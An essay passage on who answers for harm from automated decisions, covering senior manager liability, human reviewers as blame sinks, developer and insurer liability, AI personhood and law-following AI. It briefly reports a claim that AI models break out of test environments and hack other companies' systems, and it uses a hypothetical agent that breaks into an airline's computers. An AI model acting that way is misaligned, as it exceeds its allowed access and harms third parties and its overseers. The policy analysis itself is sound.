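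UK financial regulation has no senior manager role specifically for AI, and regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they didn't need to create one, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The chief operations officer would often answer for the technology, but the manager in charge of lending could also answer for a credit model's effects on borrowers. In January 2026 the committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers who use AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA replied by pointing to guidance from 2024 on how the existing rules apply, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

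An example from Addleshaw Goddard shows why managers want more protection. A manager approves a tool that did well in a pilot, knowing that it may sometimes fail in ways nobody can yet prevent. The tool cuts the average wait from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the result they would have got anyway. The other 5% suffer serious harm. The firm's lawyers see strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but call the matter arguable.

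If 200,000 customers used that tool, it would harm 10,000 of them, and perhaps no individual would answer for the harm. This is the main objection to relying on a named manager. The regime identifies whom to investigate, but it still requires fault, so it has the same problem as negligence when a reasonable decision harms people. If regulators punished the manager anyway, managers might refuse tools that help most customers. The committee heard evidence that fear of personal liability may already be slowing the use of AI.

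### Relying on a human reviewer

Another answer is to have a person approve each decision. A good reviewer can learn things the model doesn't know. If a credit model marks down an applicant for having two employers, she can call the applicant and learn that both jobs are permanent. She also makes different mistakes from the model, so she can catch errors that a second model might repeat. And if she is careless, she can be disciplined.

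That requires time and the authority to disagree. Suppose instead that she gets one minute per case and reviews 480 a day. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, about five of those cases contain mistakes. If she catches one each day, she approves about four, and after 225 working days her name is on about 900 wrong decisions.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over a failure can similarly absorb the blame for it and so protect the technology. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude,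 stalled the plane. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unpractised.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. An Uber test car hit her as she crossed a road with her bicycle. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Federal investigators blamed both her inattention and Uber's poor safety procedures. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She failed at her job, but the job was to watch a road for hours in case the software made a rare mistake, and people are bad at that kind of watching.

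In 2026 the philosopher David Danks warned that people who oversee AI could become perpetual scapegoats. This would be unfair and would weaken deterrence. A company that can replace the reviewer after each failure has less reason to fix the system, and the next reviewer will approve the same mistakes.

In a civil case, the company will usually have to pay for its employee's negligence, so making her the scapegoat doesn't save it any money. Blaming her protects the company mainly from criminal charges and bad publicity.

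Companies also have more reason to employ human reviewers if the law rewards having them. Choudhuri's *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* proposes a sliding scale for US securities law. Companies would be strictly liable if they used autonomous AI to prepare share offering documents without meaningful safeguards. If AI merely helped draft routine reports under substantial human supervision, regulators would have to prove scienter. A company could therefore face a much more lenient standard by hiring supervisors, whether or not they could catch errors.

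A regulator could test a reviewer by planting errors in the decisions she checks, as it could test a platform's auditor. If she misses 80% of them, she may be at fault if her colleagues catch most of them, but if they miss as many as she does, the problem is the job.

### Making developers and insurers pay

Developers are better able than reviewers to prevent mistakes. Herbosch argues that developers can spread the cost of safety through their prices, and that others have little chance of finding defects in complex, opaque systems. If the vendor must pay instead of each employer, as Mobley seeks from Workday, one lawsuit can lead to a correction for every customer.

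Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are drafting a rule of this kind in the SAFE AI Act. The bill would hold developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If a user asked an AI agent to find a cheap flight and it broke into an airline's computers, the airline could sue the developer even though nobody wanted the break-in. Jacobs complained of such incidents, saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

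The clause may do little for a rejected job applicant. Many hiring and lending models are not frontier models, and a developer could argue that it intended its model to reject applicants.

The sponsors released the act as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It is not yet a bill before Congress. Hashim and colleagues note that Maloy is the act's only Republican backer and that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

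Other proposals differ in what a victim would have to prove. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let public officials and private parties sue AI developers under product liability law, for instance over a defective design or a missing warning. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Senators of both parties want to add criminal liability and to cover companies that use advanced AI as well as those that make it (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

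The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, wrote a stricter model bill for US states. Under it, victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The bill would also void contracts that make others cover the developer's losses, according to the institute's summary. That provision would also be useful for ordinary harm, since a vendor with strong bargaining power could otherwise make employers pay for its model's mistakes.

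Requiring insurance could help when a company can't afford the damage it causes. The travel company described earlier is worth $6 million and has a one-in-ten chance each year of owing $30 million. If the law made it insure the whole amount, an insurer would charge at least $3 million a year without the checks and very little with them. The company would then spend $1 million on checks to save about $3 million. Insurance would restore the incentive that the company's limited assets had removed, and it could do the same for traders who can't pay for the harm they cause.

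But the insurer has to know whether the checks work, and it has to stay solvent when many customers claim at once. If 50 travel companies use the same program, one fault could cost the insurer $1.5 billion.

The main objection to holding developers liable for every mistake is that they don't control how others use their systems. An employer using hiring software, for example, chooses the cutoff and decides whether anyone reads the rejected CVs. If the vendor pays for every mistake, the employer has little reason to choose well. Herbosch, who would hold informed users responsible, wants developers to warn them about a system's limits. Such warnings work for a hospital with its own statisticians, but a shop that hires six people a year will learn little from a warning about error rates.

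Choudhuri also objects that blanket liability for unforeseeable harm would discourage innovation. Bathaee similarly worries that strict liability favours large companies over newcomers.

### Addressing the machine itself

In 2014, two Swiss artists gave a program about $100 in bitcoin each week to buy random goods from an illegal online market. The program bought ecstasy pills. The police seized its purchases, but prosecutors charged nobody.

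In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and the legal philosopher Alex Sarch consider punishing an AI for harm that would be a crime if a person caused it, but for which no person is criminally at fault. They find that this would not be incoherent. The law already convicts corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' intentions to them, and some crimes require no guilty mind. A conviction could acknowledge the wrong to the victim, and deleting a valuable system could deter the people who own and build such systems.

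They nevertheless reject the idea because it would require radical legal changes, including some form of personhood for AI, when smaller changes to the criminal law for people and broader civil liability would solve most of the problem. Law Gazette's *The Reasonable Robot*, a review of Abbott's book, shortens his answer on punishing robots to "you can't". His longer answer is that you could, but you would gain little. Deleting a lender's model hurts the lender, and a fine would hurt it just as much without destroying a system that may be easy to correct.

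Legal personhood would let an AI own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The best argument for personhood is that it would make compensation easier to get. If a developer, a data supplier and a hospital all influenced a decision, the victim could sue the AI alone and collect from a fund that the law required those three to set up, without working out who was to blame.

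Companies could use legal personhood for AI to limit what they owe. Suppose a lender makes its credit model a legal person with $100,000 of its own, and the model does $10 million of harm. The victims recover 1% of their losses, and the lender keeps its profits. A large enough compulsory fund would prevent this, but a legislature could require such a fund, or insurance, without making the model a person. Herbosch considers calls for personhood an overreaction for today's agents, though he accepts that the law may have to pay more attention to an agent's own behaviour as AI advances.

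*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when instructed to. A human employee may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent with neither might do whatever its user wants, and the paper calls such agents "AI henchmen". Under the proposal, the law would place duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

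This answer doesn't depend on anyone detecting the harm, since the agent is supposed to refuse before it happens. Another advantage is that copies of a model share its behaviour, so if a developer succeeds in teaching one model not to manipulate share prices, every copy will refuse to.

The main objection is that developers may not succeed and that much of the law is too unclear to follow. Lawyers disagree about whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims, so an agent that approves loans would have to act on one side's reading. If that reading were wrong, every copy of the agent would make the same mistake. The proposal is also better suited to agents that plan and act than to models that only produce a score. The travel company's program wrongly refused 1,000 refunds without choosing to break the law.

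### Which condition fails where

| Decision | Does the harm come to light? | Can the company pay? | Does it control the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Rarely, because applicants can't tell whether the model was wrong | Usually | Often not, if it rents the model |
| Lending | Rarely, because a refused borrower can't see how the model treats other groups | Usually | Mostly, but it can't correct a credit bureau's files |
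| Trading | Crashes do, but learned manipulation may not | Not always | Only with automatic limits, because people are too slow |
| Content moderation | Users notice a ban but may not learn its cause | Yes, for the largest platforms | Yes |

In hiring, vendor liability would help with control, but someone would still have to find the mistakes. In lending, a named manager could order tests that borrowers can't run. The 2026 credit rule makes this less useful, because a lender may not be liable for a disparity it finds but didn't intend. In trading, compulsory insurance or more capital would cover losses that a firm couldn't otherwise pay, but a human reviewer would be almost useless because trades happen so fast.

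American content moderation differs in that the three conditions mostly hold but deterrence is still weak. Under Section 230, a platform usually pays nothing for a wrongful ban, so the economic argument does not apply. A named manager or a better reviewer would add little pressure unless a legislature also gave users a legal claim or let a regulator impose fines.

### The missing evidence on deterrence

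Nobody has shown that punishing individuals reduces harm from automated decisions more than punishing their companies does. The gradual spread of the UK regime offers a way to study whether personal liability reduces harm in general. The regime covered banks from March 2016 and most firms that only the FCA regulates, including non-bank mortgage lenders, from December 2019. Researchers could compare how often the two kinds of lender wrongly refused or overcharged mortgage customers before, during and after that gap. A larger improvement at the banks would suggest that personal liability works, though researchers would have to separate its effect from that of other banking reforms in those years.

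The chance of discovery is just as uncertain, and nobody can work out how large a penalty should be without knowing it. A regulator could take a random sample of a company's refusals, have people decide each case again, and count how many of the wrongly refused customers had already complained or sued. If only one in 50 had, a tenfold penalty would still be far too small. The method would work for refunds, where the contract settles who was right, but not for rejected job applicants.
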